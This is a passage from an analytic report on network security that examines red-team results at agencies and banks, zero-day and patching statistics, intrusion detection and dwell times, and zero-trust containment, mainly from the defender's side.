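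The agency's security centre learned of the attack after five months, when CISA told it. Five months is the minimum time the red team could have stayed, because CISA chose when to reveal the attack. The agency's software had quarantined several of the team's tools, including the file from its first phishing email, but checking those alerts was not always part of the staff's daily routine. Some system administrators had also spent weeks looking into odd behaviour on their servers without telling the security centre. The red team watched them investigate and moved its foothold.

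CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) describes a third test, at another critical infrastructure organization. This time the team took over both the domain and sensitive business systems. The organization had relied too heavily on security software on individual computers and had done too little to protect the network between them.

CISA's teams got into all three organizations, but these tests are a poor basis for estimating a general success rate. CISA publishes these accounts so that others can learn from them, so it probably favours tests where a lot went wrong. Even if CISA had picked the three at random, a team that succeeded only 60% of the time would get into all three about one time in five.

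### Banks

Large banks have more reason than most companies to defend themselves well, and regulators who check whether they do. In Britain, the Bank of England and two other financial regulators run the CBEST programme, which was in its tenth year when the Bank's *2024 CBEST Thematic* (2024) appeared. Testers study how real attackers behave and imitate them against a bank's live systems, which gives more realistic results than an audit of whether the right policies exist.

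The latest edition, the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic*, came out in January 2026, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's note *UK regulators publish joint 2025 CBEST thematic report* (2026). The Bank believes CBEST gives strong assurance and helps make the financial sector more resilient, but the weaknesses the programme finds are often basic. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* highlighted slow or incomplete patching and poor control over who can log in to what. The financial news service FIN also reported "continued gaps" in basic defences from the 2024 edition.

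The regulators publish the CBEST reports to spread lessons through the sector, and a list of common weaknesses can't show how often the testers succeed. A bank may be slow to patch its servers and still stop the testers before they reach its payment systems. The reports are better evidence that basic faults persist even at closely supervised institutions that can afford to fix them.

### Is entry inevitable, or do organizations neglect the basics?

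Observers disagree about what this record means. Some, including DOT&E in 2022 and the NSA's Debora Plunkett before it, conclude that strong attackers will get in and defenders should plan for it. Others blame organizations for failing to do simple things they already know how to do. The Cyber Safety Review Board took this view of Microsoft when it called the 2023 theft of government email preventable.

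Many of the test results support the charge of neglect. In one of the weapon tests that GAO reviewed, the programme had fixed only one of 20 flaws from an earlier assessment, and the testers used the same flaws to take control again. Officials said they had worked out a solution but had not put it in place because of a contractor's error. The federal agency could also have patched its server and changed its eight-year-old passwords.

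But a red team with limited time takes the easiest way in, so the fault it used may not have been the only one available. If the federal agency had patched its web server, CISA's team would still have had its phishing emails, which worked and didn't depend on the server. The infrastructure organization in the 2022 test had closed the easy routes from the internet, but the team got in by inviting people to a meeting. An organization with thousands of employees can't count on all of them to turn down a convincing invitation.

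That test is good evidence that a first foothold is hard to prevent, but neglect explains much of the team's later progress. Ordinary users had administrator rights they shouldn't have had, and 52 recently active machines were set up to store reusable login passes for everyone who connected to them. The organization did better where it had taken more care. The team obtained scrambled passwords for 610 accounts used by automated services but couldn't crack any of them, which slowed the team down in the early weeks. The sensitive systems were on separate networks, and the second login code protected one of them until the test ended. The claim that attackers always get in may therefore be close to true for one employee's computer, but much too pessimistic for the systems that matter most.

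Neglected flaws can also be hard to fix quickly. Officials on one weapons programme told GAO that they were supposed to install software fixes within 21 days, but that fully testing a fix could take months. Testing matters more for an aircraft or missile than for an email server, because a software crash after an update could be catastrophic rather than a nuisance.

The disagreement affects how institutions should spend their money. If most break-ins come from neglect, better patching and login controls should prevent many of them. If a strong attacker would find another route, the same work will mainly delay the attacker, and more of the money should go to finding and containing intruders. The tests give some support to both kinds of spending, but we can't determine the right split from them because they rarely show how the same attackers would have fared once the organization had fixed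 its faults.

The lack of a success rate matters less when an organization is deciding whether to prepare for an intruder at all. Its yearly chance of a break-in by a strong attacker is roughly the chance that such an attacker targets it, multiplied by the chance that the attack then succeeds. Red-team tests help estimate only the second number. If that number is between 50% and 100%, which the published tests make plausible but don't prove, the uncertainty changes the yearly risk by a factor of two at most. The chance of being targeted could easily differ a hundredfold between a pump maker and a national telephone company.

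## Why does a determined attacker usually find a way in?

Many break-ins result from neglect, but even a careful organization is at a disadvantage against a patient attacker, because only one of the attacker's attempts has to succeed.

### Repeated attempts

Let *p* now stand for the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and *n* for the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that they all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

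1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

An attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 10% chance of getting in after 10 attempts, 50% after 69 and 95% after 300. Halving the chance per attempt to 0.5% still leaves a 78% chance after 300 attempts.

Correlated attempts, which tend to succeed or fail together, add much less to an attacker's chance of getting in than independent ones do. Sending 300 copies of the same fake invoice may do little better than sending one, because a mail filter that blocks the first copy will probably block the rest. A sensible attacker therefore sends different stories to different people and tries different machines. Failed attempts can also help the defender if an employee reports a strange email and the security staff warn everyone else.

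### One rare flaw among a million

The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that defenders of large, complex software have almost no hope of finding and fixing the flaws before an attacker finds one, even if they have far more resources.

He imagined a product with a million bugs, each of which would take a tester a billion hours on average to find. In his example, Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants the British Army's list of informers in Belfast. Paddy has a day job, so he can test the software for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who works for the British Army, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and help from allied governments, which give him 10 million hours of testing a year.

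Suppose a system has a million bugs and a tester finds one about every 1,000 hours. In a year, Paddy, the attacker, tests for 1,000 hours and finds one bug, while Brian, the defender, tests for 10 million hours and finds 10,000. Brian has still found only 1% of the bugs, so the chance that Paddy's is among them is 1%. Anderson's original figures were 100,000 bugs and 10%, but Brian would need 100 million hours to find that many. The correction strengthens Anderson's argument because it makes Brian less likely to have found Paddy's bug.

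The general form follows from the repeated-attempts formula, with the defender now making the attempts. Let θ be the mean time needed to find a given flaw. Each hour of testing has a chance of 1/θ of exposing it, so the chance that it survives *T* hours is (1 − 1/θ)^*T*. When θ is large, this is very nearly exp(−*T*/θ). The share of flaws that the defender has found after testing time *T* is therefore

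1 − exp(−*T*/θ).

Brian needs *T* to be 2.3 times θ, or 2.3 billion hours, for a 90% chance of having found Paddy's bug. That would take more than a million people working full time for a year, while Paddy works alone in the evenings.

More time doesn't solve Brian's problem either, because Paddy keeps finding more bugs. Suppose Brian had 100 million hours a year, the amount needed for Anderson's 10%. After ten years he would have found 63% of all the bugs and Paddy would have found ten, but the chance that Brian had found all ten of Paddy's would be about 1%.

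In this model, both sides search at random and all bugs are equally hard to find. In practice, some bugs are much easier to find, and both sides will tend to find those, so Brian should do better than the formula implies. Most bugs are also useless to an attacker. Anderson considered the case where only 1% affect security. Paddy would then need 100 helpers, or other attackers to trade with, to find one useful flaw a year, which is still a tiny effort compared with Brian's.

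Anderson saw two better options for the defender. One change can sometimes remove a whole family of flaws, as when a new compiler prevents a common type of memory error. Designers can also make the security-critical part of a system small enough for them to find all its bugs, which was the idea behind the security kernel that Karger and Schell wanted in 1974. Anderson doubted that anyone would sell such a system soon, because it would make life harder for application developers.

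### The supply of zero-days

Anderson made up his numbers to illustrate a point, but sixteen years later *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) provided real data. The two RAND researchers obtained records of 207 exploits, which are pieces of code that take advantage of a flaw. A private group that the study calls BUSBY had collected them between 2002 and 2016, mostly by finding the flaws itself. Ablon and Bogart checked how many of these flaws other people had since found and made public.

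RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* found that outsiders typically discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of a stockpile of zero-day flaws within a year. If an attacker holds ten zero-days and each independently has that chance of discovery, the attacker will still have all ten after a year more than half the time. Over the full 14 years, the share that outsiders had found rose to 40%, so a claim about how often two groups find the same flaw means little without a time period.

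Ablon and Bogart also estimated how long a flaw stays secret. Many flaws were still secret when the study ended, so the researchers fitted a curve to the 127 cases with suitable dates and extended it. This gave an average of 6.9 years, with a margin of error from 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter of the flaws became public within about 18 months, and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. The 6.9-year average and the 5.7% figure can't be derived from each other because they come from different calculations on different parts of the data.

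The chosen curve was exponential, as in Anderson's argument, which means that an old secret flaw is no more likely to come to light in the next year than a new one. This only weakly supports his model, because other curves also fitted reasonably well. The low rate of rediscovery better supports his main point, that people searching the same software mostly find different flaws.

The flaws BUSBY held may not be typical. Of those it bought from outsiders, the few that later became public lasted less than a year and a half on average. In a separate RAND analysis of published flaws, the average life was about three years for two kinds of IT infrastructure, longer than for other software. Two rival intelligence services that look in the same places with the same methods might also find the same flaws more often than BUSBY and the public did.

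After finding a usable flaw, BUSBY's researchers took a median of 22 days to turn it into a working exploit. From data on software flaws, Ablon and Bogart concluded that any serious attacker could get an affordable zero-day for almost any target. In line with the assume-breach doctrine, they advised defenders to consider "starting from the assumption of compromise" and designing systems to contain the damage.

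In its latest full-year count, Google's threat intelligence group counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023 (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026, *Look What You Made Us Patch*). These figures include only zero-days that somebody detected and disclosed. Of the 90, 43 were in products made for organizations, and about half of those were in security and networking equipment. Much of that equipment sits on the network perimeter and can't run the software that detects intruders on ordinary computers. A company that buys another firewall may therefore be giving attackers another place to break in, where it will struggle to see them.

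Google's average rose from 8 zero-days a month in 2025 to 11 a month between January and August 2026, according to *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026).

### Ways in that need no zero-day

Ninety zero-days a year is few for all the world's attackers, and most of them break in without one. Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci (2022), in *Software Updates Strategies*, used more than 500 public reports to build a database of 352 campaigns by 86 APT groups between 2008 and January 2020. For each campaign, they recorded how the attackers got in and which software flaws they used.

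Of the 352 campaigns, 190 involved no known use of a software flaw. Another 119 used only flaws that were already public when the attackers exploited them. The remaining 43, or 12% of the total, used at least one flaw that was not yet public. Some of the 119 may still have been hard to stop, because a flaw can become public before the software's maker has issued a fix.

The true share of campaigns that used secret flaws is probably higher. Victims and investigators are more likely to miss an attack that uses such a flaw, and the reports were unclear about how the attackers got in for 38 of the campaigns counted as using no flaw. But the database shows that groups with the skill and money to use zero-days often attacked without them. It makes sense for them to save a zero-day for a target they can't break into with an ordinary email.

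Di Tizio and colleagues then estimated how much fast patching would have helped. For the roughly 70 campaigns that had exploited any of five common programs, including Microsoft Office and Adobe's Flash, they compared the attack dates with the update dates. A company that installed every update on the day of its release would still have been open to 22% of these campaigns. That figure is optimistic because the reports gave only the month of each attack. If the attackers always struck before that month's update, the share rises to 58%.

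A company that waited a month to install updates was exposed to between 58% and 64% of the campaigns, and one that waited seven months was exposed to between 86% and 88%. These figures are upper limits, because Di Tizio and colleagues assumed that a group that used a flaw once would keep using it until the end of the period.

Few companies can install an update the day it comes out, because their staff have to test it first. Kotzias and colleagues, whose work Di Tizio and colleagues cite, found that companies take more than 200 days to update 90% of their machines. Di Tizio and colleagues found that a company that waited for news of a flaw before updating needed 44 updates over the 12 years instead of 357, and was almost as safe as one that installed every update with the same one-month delay.

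Attackers have become quick to exploit flaws after a fix is released but before it is installed. Markovic reports that they exploited 141 flaws in the first eight months of 2026, already more than the 127 in all of 2025, and that Google's researchers attribute most of the growth to flaws that already had fixes. After a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software was disclosed, one group was exploiting it within four days and five more within a week, so a monthly patching schedule would have been too slow for all six.

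Attackers used only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026. Defenders could ignore nearly all the others if they knew in advance which ones attackers would use, but they have to guess, and a wrong guess can leave open a flaw that an attacker wants.

### Employees and suppliers

Tailored phishing emails were by far the most common way in, appearing in 252 of the 352 campaigns that Di Tizio and colleagues studied. Some emails carried an exploit, but 130 campaigns used phishing without exploiting any software flaw. Keeping a computer fully patched doesn't help much when an employee types a password into a fake login page.

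The number of employees matters in the same way as the number of attempts. Suppose each of the pump company's 2,000 staff has a 0.2% chance of falling for a well-made email. If the attacker writes to all of them, there is a 98% chance that at least one does. Training that halves each person's chance lowers this to 86%. Writing to everyone at once would be reckless, since somebody would report it, but an attacker with a year can write to a few people a week.

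Suppliers give attackers more ways in, and the company doesn't control them. If 50 suppliers have software or staff with access to its network, and each has a 1% chance a year of letting an intruder through, the chance that at least one will do so in a given year is about 40%. This example probably overstates the risk for most companies. Di Tizio and colleagues recorded only five campaigns that came through a supplier, although their data ends just before SolarWinds sent out its altered updates.

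The average risk also hides the fact that one breach can expose many organizations at once. A single break-in at SolarWinds exposed thousands of its customers. Software makers are also attractive targets because attackers can use stolen source code to look for new flaws in the products their customers use. Charrier and colleagues describe a 2025 campaign in which spies linked to China went after technology companies' intellectual property, possibly including source code.

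### Incentives

Anderson argued that many of these well-known weaknesses go unfixed because the people responsible for fixing them often don't bear the losses when security fails.

His clearest example is fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, so the banks grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, mainly because they had a reason to spend the money well.

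Software makers have their own reasons to neglect security. People want the program that everyone else uses, and switching later is expensive, so the first company to reach a market can keep it for years. Anderson described the resulting attitude as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" and thought it was perfectly rational for the company. Strict security would also slow down the outside developers whose applications make a product popular.

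Customers can't easily correct this by buying safer products, because they can't tell which ones are safer. Anderson borrowed an example from the economist George Akerlof, in which half the used cars for sale are good and worth $3,000, and half are bad and worth $1,000. Buyers who can't tell them apart will offer $2,000. The owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars remain and the price falls to $1,000. In the same way, a company that spends heavily on securing its software may be unable to charge more for it. The vendors who told Karger and Schell that customers wouldn't pay for impenetrable systems may well have been right.

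Governments also have a reason to keep flaws secret. An American spy agency that discovers a flaw in Windows can report it and protect 250 million Americans, Anderson wrote, or keep quiet and use it against 500 million Europeans and Japanese. The agency's bosses give it credit for successful operations, but they probably won't find out when foreign spies succeed against Americans.

These incentives can change, as the American banks show. Anderson and Moore's *The Economics of Information Security* later described incentives as becoming as important as technical design to dependable systems. But a company that improves its own incentives still depends on software from makers who haven't improved theirs.

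### What a bigger budget can do

Spending more on defense should lower the chance that any one attempt succeeds. The table gives the chance that an attacker gets in at least once, assuming independent attempts.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 300 attempts | 3,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 3% | 26% |

A tenfold improvement helps a lot against an attacker who gives up after 300 attempts, but very little against one who responds by making ten times as many. Criminals looking for easy money will usually go elsewhere, but a spy service that wants one particular company's drawings can't get them from somebody else.

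If 300 attempts give an attacker a 95% chance of getting in, a defender who wanted to cut that chance to 5% would have to make each attempt almost 60 times less likely to succeed. If every doubling of the security budget halved the chance per attempt, that would take nearly 60 times the budget. This estimate is probably optimistic, since organizations tend to fix the cheap problems first.

So a richer defender should suffer fewer break-ins than a poorer one facing the same attackers, but will seldom bring the chance of a break-in close to zero. The exceptions should come from changes that defeat many kinds of attempt at once, like Anderson's compiler. Web browsers may be a real example. They accounted for less than 10% of the zero-days that Charrier and colleagues counted in 2025, far below their share in 2021 and 2022. Google's researchers take this as a sign that browser hardening is working,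 though they also think attackers have got better at hiding.

An attacker who gets in must still reach the objective. Suppose an attacker has a 95% chance of entry but then faces two more barriers, with a 30% chance of passing each. With one try at each barrier, the attacker has less than a 9% chance of reaching the objective. But an undetected intruder can keep trying. With ten independent tries at each barrier, the chance of passing each one rises to 97%, and the chance of reaching the objective rises to about 90%.

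## How well do detection and response work once an attacker is inside?

An attacker trying to break in can fail hundreds of times and needs to succeed only once. After getting in, the attacker has to avoid notice at every step, because a defender who spots one trace can start looking for the rest. Much of the hope in the assume-breach doctrine depends on this reversal.

The spies who wanted the pump company's drawings had five steps left after the accountant opened the invoice. They had to install a foothold, copy the technician's credentials, log in to an engineer's workstation, open the file store and send the drawings out. If they had an 80% chance of getting through each step unseen, and the steps were independent, their chance of getting through all five unseen would be 0.8^5, or about 33%. With ten steps it would be 11%. Noticing them at the last step may be too late, and the chance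 that somebody would notice them before the drawings started to leave is 1 − 0.8^4, or 59%.

Detection also makes repeated attempts riskier. An intruder who can try each of two internal barriers ten times has a good chance of passing both, but failed tries can set off alarms. If each try has a 5% chance of raising an alarm that someone acts on, the intruder has only a 36% chance of making all 20 tries without triggering a response.

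The steps are often not independent. An intruder who works from a machine without sensors, or through an administrator's account that nobody monitors, may get through five steps as easily as one. The 80% figure is also not especially pessimistic for a quiet intruder, since CISA's red team at the infrastructure organization went mostly unnoticed even when it was trying to attract attention.

### Protection time, detection time and reaction time

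The security writer Winn Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, proposed measuring security in units of time. He later wrote in Times Higher Education that he and a companion had worked out the idea on bar napkins in Warsaw, while their hosts were five hours late. A system is secure if

*P* > *D* + *R*,

where *P* is the time its protections hold an attacker up, *D* is the time the defender takes to detect the attack and *R* is the time the defender takes to react and stop it.

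Schwartau's example is a jewellery shop. One hammer blow breaks the window, so it offers no real protection. The alarm goes off within a second and the police take about two minutes to arrive, which gives the robbers 121 seconds. He thought nobody could measure how long a computer network's protections would hold, so he cautiously set *P* to zero there too. The exposure time, during which the intruder can do as they like, is then *D* + *R*. In his network example, software detects the attack in 10 seconds, but it takes two minutes to notify someone, five for that person to reach a keyboard and two to fix the problem. The total is 9 minutes and 10 seconds, and it would be longer if the person were asleep or on a plane. He had seen notification alone take as long as 64 hours.

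Setting *P* to zero is too pessimistic for most espionage. The pump company's attackers needed 60 days to reach the drawings, so the company could have protected the drawings by detecting and removing the intruders within that time, but it took 100 days just to notice them. Least privilege would have helped by raising *P*, and better monitoring would have helped by lowering *D*.

Figures from the security firm Mandiant suggest that many organizations detect intruders too late to stop them. Kutscher (2024), in *M-Trends 2024*, reported that Mandiant's red teams needed five to seven days on average to reach their objectives. In 2023, the median intruder at Mandiant's clients went unnoticed for 10 days. The comparison is rough because the red teams and the real intruders attacked different networks.

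Criminals can move much faster than that. *How Faster Cyber-Attacks Are Reshaping Cybersecurity Strategy* (Palmer, 2026) cites figures from the security company CrowdStrike showing that average "breakout time" fell from 84 minutes in 2022 to 29 minutes in 2025. Palmer describes this as the time from entry to the end of the theft, but CrowdStrike normally uses the term for the time until an intruder moves to a second machine. A team as quick as the one in Schwartau's example could usually step in before that move, but a team that takes an hour to look at an alert would usually be too late.

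### How defenders look for an intruder

Logs, the oldest source of evidence, record logins, connections and file access, and the security team searches them for signs of trouble. They have to cover the right places and go back far enough. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) describes organizations that carefully log traffic at the perimeter but record little of what passes between their own machines, so investigators can't trace lateral movement. Many delete logs after 90 days to save money. Intruders with administrator rights can erase the logs on a machine they control, so it is safer to send copies elsewhere immediately and raise an alarm if a machine stops sending them.

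Endpoint sensors are programs on individual computers that monitor what other programs do. They record more detail than ordinary logs, but organizations typically keep the full record for only seven to 30 days. Much perimeter equipment and many hypervisors (the software that lets one physical machine act as several virtual ones) can't run these sensors, so state spies have moved onto both.

The defender must then decide which records look suspicious. One method compares them with signatures, which are descriptions of known attacks. In tests sponsored by the Pentagon's research agency in the late 1990s, detection rates for signature systems fell sharply when the attacks were new to them. Signatures are also little use against someone who logs in with a stolen password and uses the administrators' own tools. In the ransomware cases that Mandiant investigated in 2025, legitimate tools turned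 up much more often than malware. (Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment to unlock them.)

The alternative is to build a behavioural baseline of what each user or machine normally does, and to raise an alert when behaviour departs from it. This can expose an attack that nobody has seen before, and it suits the defender, who should know the business better than an intruder. The State Department's rule for spotting unusual mailbox access worked this way, and an unexpected second phone on one account led FireEye to the SolarWinds back door. But legitimate behaviour also changes, such as when somebody gets a new job or works late. A patient intruder can change an account's behaviour gradually, until the baseline includes the intrusion.

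Decoys avoid some of these problems. A defender can set up a fake file server, or leave a password for an account that no employee uses. Hardly anyone has an innocent reason to touch these, so an alert from a decoy deserves attention. But a decoy only works if the intruder touches it, and one who already knows where the drawings are may never do so.

None of these tools removes an intruder unless somebody responds to its alerts. In *The Speed of Security*, Schneier (2003) described firewalls and similar products as sensors that trained people had to monitor around the clock.

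### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company's systems record a million events a day, and ten of them are the work of an intruder. The company buys a detector that flags 99% of malicious events and only 0.1% of innocent ones. Each day it will produce about ten real alerts and 1,000 false ones. The share of alerts that are real is

(10 × 0.99) / (10 × 0.99 + 999,990 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0098,

or about one in a hundred.

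Flagging every malicious event would barely raise the share of alerts that are real. Reducing false alarms a hundredfold, to one per 100,000 innocent events, would make about half the alerts real. In 2000, Stefan Axelsson argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that false alarms are therefore what limits a detector's usefulness. People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge an alert by the detector's accuracy and forget how rare intrusions are.

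Axelsson imagined a small site with a few dozen workstations that produced a million records a day. Two intrusions a day affected ten records each. With a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, 66% of alerts would be real if the detector caught every malicious record, and 58% if it caught only 70% of them. Drawing on studies of power station and paper mill operators, he thought most of them would lose faith in an alarm long before half its warnings were false. Operators in GAO's weapon test behaved much as he expected when they ignored an intrusion alarm that was always red.

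He compared this standard with published tests of detectors. Systems that looked for unusual behaviour raised at least ten times too many false alarms to meet it, while the best signature systems came close to meeting it. Those products are no longer in use, but the same arithmetic applies to their successors. Mandiant describes security teams that let alerts pile up and then close them in bulk without proper analysis.

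The problem is less hopeless than the calculation suggests, partly because an intruder usually causes more than one suspicious event. Axelsson accepted that somebody using a stolen identity might affect many more records than he had assumed. If the company in the first example acted only when two independent detectors of the same quality flagged an event, it would get about one false alert a day and nearly ten real ones. But real detectors aren't independent, and an engineer who logs in at midnight from a new laptop may set off both. Defenders can also wait for more evidence before they act. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses "waiting-time policies" as a middle course between chasing every signal and ignoring them all. Under Schwartau's rule, though, any time spent waiting gives the intruder longer to act.

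A company can also make intruders easier to spot by making innocent behaviour less varied. If employees install software only from an approved collection, for example, an unfamiliar program is much more suspicious. Mandiant recommends this, but someone has to keep the collection useful enough that staff don't work around it.

Mandiant also describes a company that was still recovering from ransomware when someone downloaded another infected program, which let in a different criminal group. This group moved to other machines and created accounts, but the security team, already on alert from the earlier attack, removed it within two hours. The team was still responding to the group's actions once inside rather than to the infected download, which would have been easier to deal with.

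### What the dwell times show

Mandiant has published statistics from its investigations since 2010. The latest cover targeted attacks that it spent more than 500,000 hours investigating in 2025. For each attack, Mandiant counts the days from the first evidence of the attacker's presence to detection, and it reports the median.

| Year | All cases (median days) | Victim found the intruder | Someone else told the victim |
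|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | – | – |
| 2015 | 146 | 56 | 320 |
| 2018 | 78 | 50.5 | 184 |
| 2020 | 24 | 12 | 73 |
| 2022 | 16 | 13 | 19 |
| 2023 | 10 | 9 | 13 |
| 2024 | 11 | 10 | 11 |
| 2025 | 14 | 9 | 25 |

Part of the fall in median dwell time from 416 days to 14 comes from a change in the kind of attack rather than from better detection. Ransomware gangs have to announce themselves to get paid, which ends the dwell time whether or not the victim's detection works. If five quiet intrusions last 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 days, the median is 60. Adding four ransomware attacks that last four days each lowers the median to 20, even though nobody has found a quiet intruder any sooner.

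Something like this happened in 2020, when the overall median dwell time fell from 56 days to 24. SecurityWeek's *Breaches Detected Faster, But Ransomware Surge a Major Factor* reported that ransomware had grown from 14% of Mandiant's cases to 25% in a year. The median dwell time for ransomware was five days, compared with 45 for everything else. Mandiant wrote that ransomware had "undoubtedly" pulled down the median in the Americas.

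The last column of the table has the same problem, because "someone else" includes the attackers. Its 2024 median was 11 days, but *M-Trends 2025* (Kutscher, 2025) gives separate figures of five days when the attacker told the victim and 26 days when another outsider did, such as the police or a security company.

Ransomware can't explain the whole improvement. It made up only 13% of Mandiant's cases in 2025, and those came to light after a median of nine days. Among the other cases that year, about 40% came to light within a week and about 13% took more than six months, compared with 15% and 32% of all cases in 2018. Other criminals who steal data and then demand money may account for some of the change, but many defenders have probably become faster too.

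The rise from 11 days to 14 in 2025 is equally weak evidence that they have become slower. Mandiant attributes the rise largely to espionage and to North Koreans who got jobs as remote IT workers under false identities. Both kinds of case had a median of 122 days. When victims found the intruder themselves, the median fell by a day.

For an institution worried about a state, the 122-day median matters more than the 14-day one, and some spies stay much longer. The average dwell time was 393 days in cases involving BRICKSTORM, a back door that a suspected Chinese group installed on network devices and other equipment without endpoint sensors. That average is a mean, which a few very long cases can raise, so it isn't directly comparable with the medians. The group copied whole virtual machines, including domain controllers, to get passwords, and then logged in as ordinary administrators. A typical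 victim kept logs for 90 days, so by the time it noticed the intrusion, it no longer had a record of how the attackers had got in.

In 2025, 52% of Mandiant's clients first detected the intrusion themselves. Another 34% learned of it from a third party, and the remaining 14% from the attackers. The share that detected it themselves was 62% in 2017 and 43% in 2024, and it has fluctuated since 2017 without a clear trend. These figures, too, leave out intrusions that nobody has discovered.

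A shorter dwell time doesn't necessarily mean less damage. SecurityWeek made this point about Mandiant's 2021 figures, in which ransomware attacks in the Americas and Europe typically took four days. A gang that can shut down a hospital in four days may do more harm than a spy who spends a year on a network and finds nothing useful.

Some criminal groups break into a network and hand their access to another group, which steals data or installs ransomware. Mandiant found that the median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Groups that break in used to look for buyers on criminal forums, but many now install their partner's software automatically during the original infection.

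Victims may have longer than 22 seconds to respond, because the hand-off only gives the partner access, which the partner may not use until later. In one 2025 case, the hand-off came about 70 minutes after the infection, and the ransomware group started work 45 minutes after that. Only 9% of Mandiant's cases involved this division of labour, up from 4% in 2022. But fast hand-offs mean that a security team can no longer safely leave a minor malware alert until the next morning.

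### Eviction and recovery

After detection, the intruder regains the advantage, because the defender has to find every foothold to remove them. If there are eight, and investigators have an independent 90% chance of finding each one, they will find all eight only 43% of the time. Clumsy removal efforts can also warn the intruder. CISA's red team, for example, watched system administrators investigate and moved its foothold.

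Responding quickly can conflict with finding everything the attacker has compromised. A spy who has been inside for a year may be worth watching for another week while investigators map the footholds. But ransomware gangs often gain administrative control within hours, and Mandiant has seen defenders disconnect their own identity system, which checks logins across the network, to try to stop the spread, even though this also shuts down much of the business. Schwartau advised managers to agree in advance on what staff may do in such an emergency, having seen companies come to a virtual halt because they had no procedures.

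The surest way to remove unknown footholds is to wipe the affected systems and rebuild them. A clean rebuild requires copies of data and software that the intruder couldn't alter, a separate network where staff can check restored machines before reconnecting them, and an identity system that the company can trust.

Identity systems attract intruders because control of one can give access to almost everything else. An intruder who has stolen the system's signing secret, as CISA's red team did in 2022, can keep forging login passes even after every employee has changed their password. In a Windows network, defenders must reset that secret twice, because the system still accepts passes signed with the previous one. If the intruder has compromised more of the system, the company may have to build a new one while the old one keeps running, which can extend recovery from days to weeks. Staff may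 also need another way to communicate, since email often relies on the same logins and the intruder may be reading it.

Ransomware gangs attack backups because a company that can restore its files has less reason to pay. In one case Mandiant investigated, the attackers took control of the servers that managed the backups and extracted the passwords stored there. They used stolen credentials to delete millions of backup objects from cloud storage. Another victim had stored its backups so that nobody could alter or delete them, and the data survived. But the attackers had deleted the backup system's settings, and the company needed lengthy help from the supplier before it could start restoring data.

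Some attackers put back doors into the templates and management tools that a company uses to set up new machines, so rebuilding a machine reinstalls the intruder's access. Karger and Schell's compiler trap door used the same trick in the 1970s. The executive edition of Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* advises companies to separate backups and hypervisors from the main identity system, keep offline or unalterable copies of the identity system itself, and regularly practise restoring from isolated backups. These measures cost money and slow administrators' daily work, which is probably why many victims didn't have them.

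Even a perfect rebuild can't make stolen information secret again. Mandiant found evidence of data theft in 40% of its 2025 investigations. A hospital can treat patients again once it restores its systems, but restoring systems does little for a company whose pump drawings have reached a competitor.

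## Does zero trust contain an intruder who is already inside?

Removing an intruder is much easier if the intruder could reach only a few machines. Zero trust is meant to ensure this by checking every request, even one from inside the company's network.

*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as Special Publication 800-207, is the standard description of zero trust. It uses the example of an airport boarding area, where everyone who has passed the security checkpoint is trusted and can move around freely. Zero trust shrinks the trusted area by moving the checkpoints as close as possible to whatever they protect.

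### One request, step by step

Suppose someone in human resources wants to open the staff database from a company laptop. A small program on the laptop, called the agent, intercepts the request and sends it to the policy administrator, software that opens and closes connections. The policy administrator passes the request to the policy engine, which applies the company's rules and approves or denies it.

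The policy engine compares the request with signals about identity, device and context. Identity signals include the account's role and the login checks it has passed. Device signals show whether the laptop belongs to the company, has the latest updates and carries any unapproved software. Context covers the time, the location, the account's past behaviour and reports of current attacks. The database's owners can add other requirements, such as a ban on connections from abroad.

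If the answer is yes, the policy administrator sets up an encrypted channel between the agent and a gateway directly in front of the database. The agent and the gateway form the policy enforcement point, because all traffic between the laptop and the database has to pass through them. The channel closes when the employee finishes, when the session times out or when the policy administrator cuts it off in response to a security alert. Permission to open the staff database doesn't carry over to payroll, which needs a new decision.

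Organizations can often choose how much weight to give each signal. Strict rules will lock out an employee working from a hotel, but loose rules may let in a thief who logs in from one.

### A stolen laptop on two networks

Suppose a thief steals an accountant's laptop at the pump company while the accountant is logged in. The company has 1,999 other laptops, 150 servers and 50 printers. On a flat network, which has no internal barriers, the stolen laptop can send traffic to all 2,199 of them. The accountant's password won't work on most of them, but the thief can check each one for a missing update or a default password. If 2% have such a weakness, the thief can take over about 44 machines, any of which may hold other people's credentials.

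Now suppose the company divides the network into segments, with a gateway in front of each application, and the accountant's job needs six applications. The thief can contact only those six. If each has the same 2% chance of an easy weakness, the chance that at least one has such a weakness is 1 − 0.98^6, or about 11%. When the accountant reports the theft, the company marks the laptop as lost and the policy administrator cuts its connections. On the flat network, the company can also disable the accountant's account, but by then the thief may be using somebody else's.

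Large segments take away much of this benefit. Some old systems can't work with a gateway of their own, so one gateway has to protect a whole group. If one of the accountant's six applications sits in a group of 20 old servers, the thief can contact 25 machines, and the chance that at least one has an easy weakness rises to 40%. The thief's reach also depends on whose laptop is stolen, since an administrator's might give access to 300 systems.

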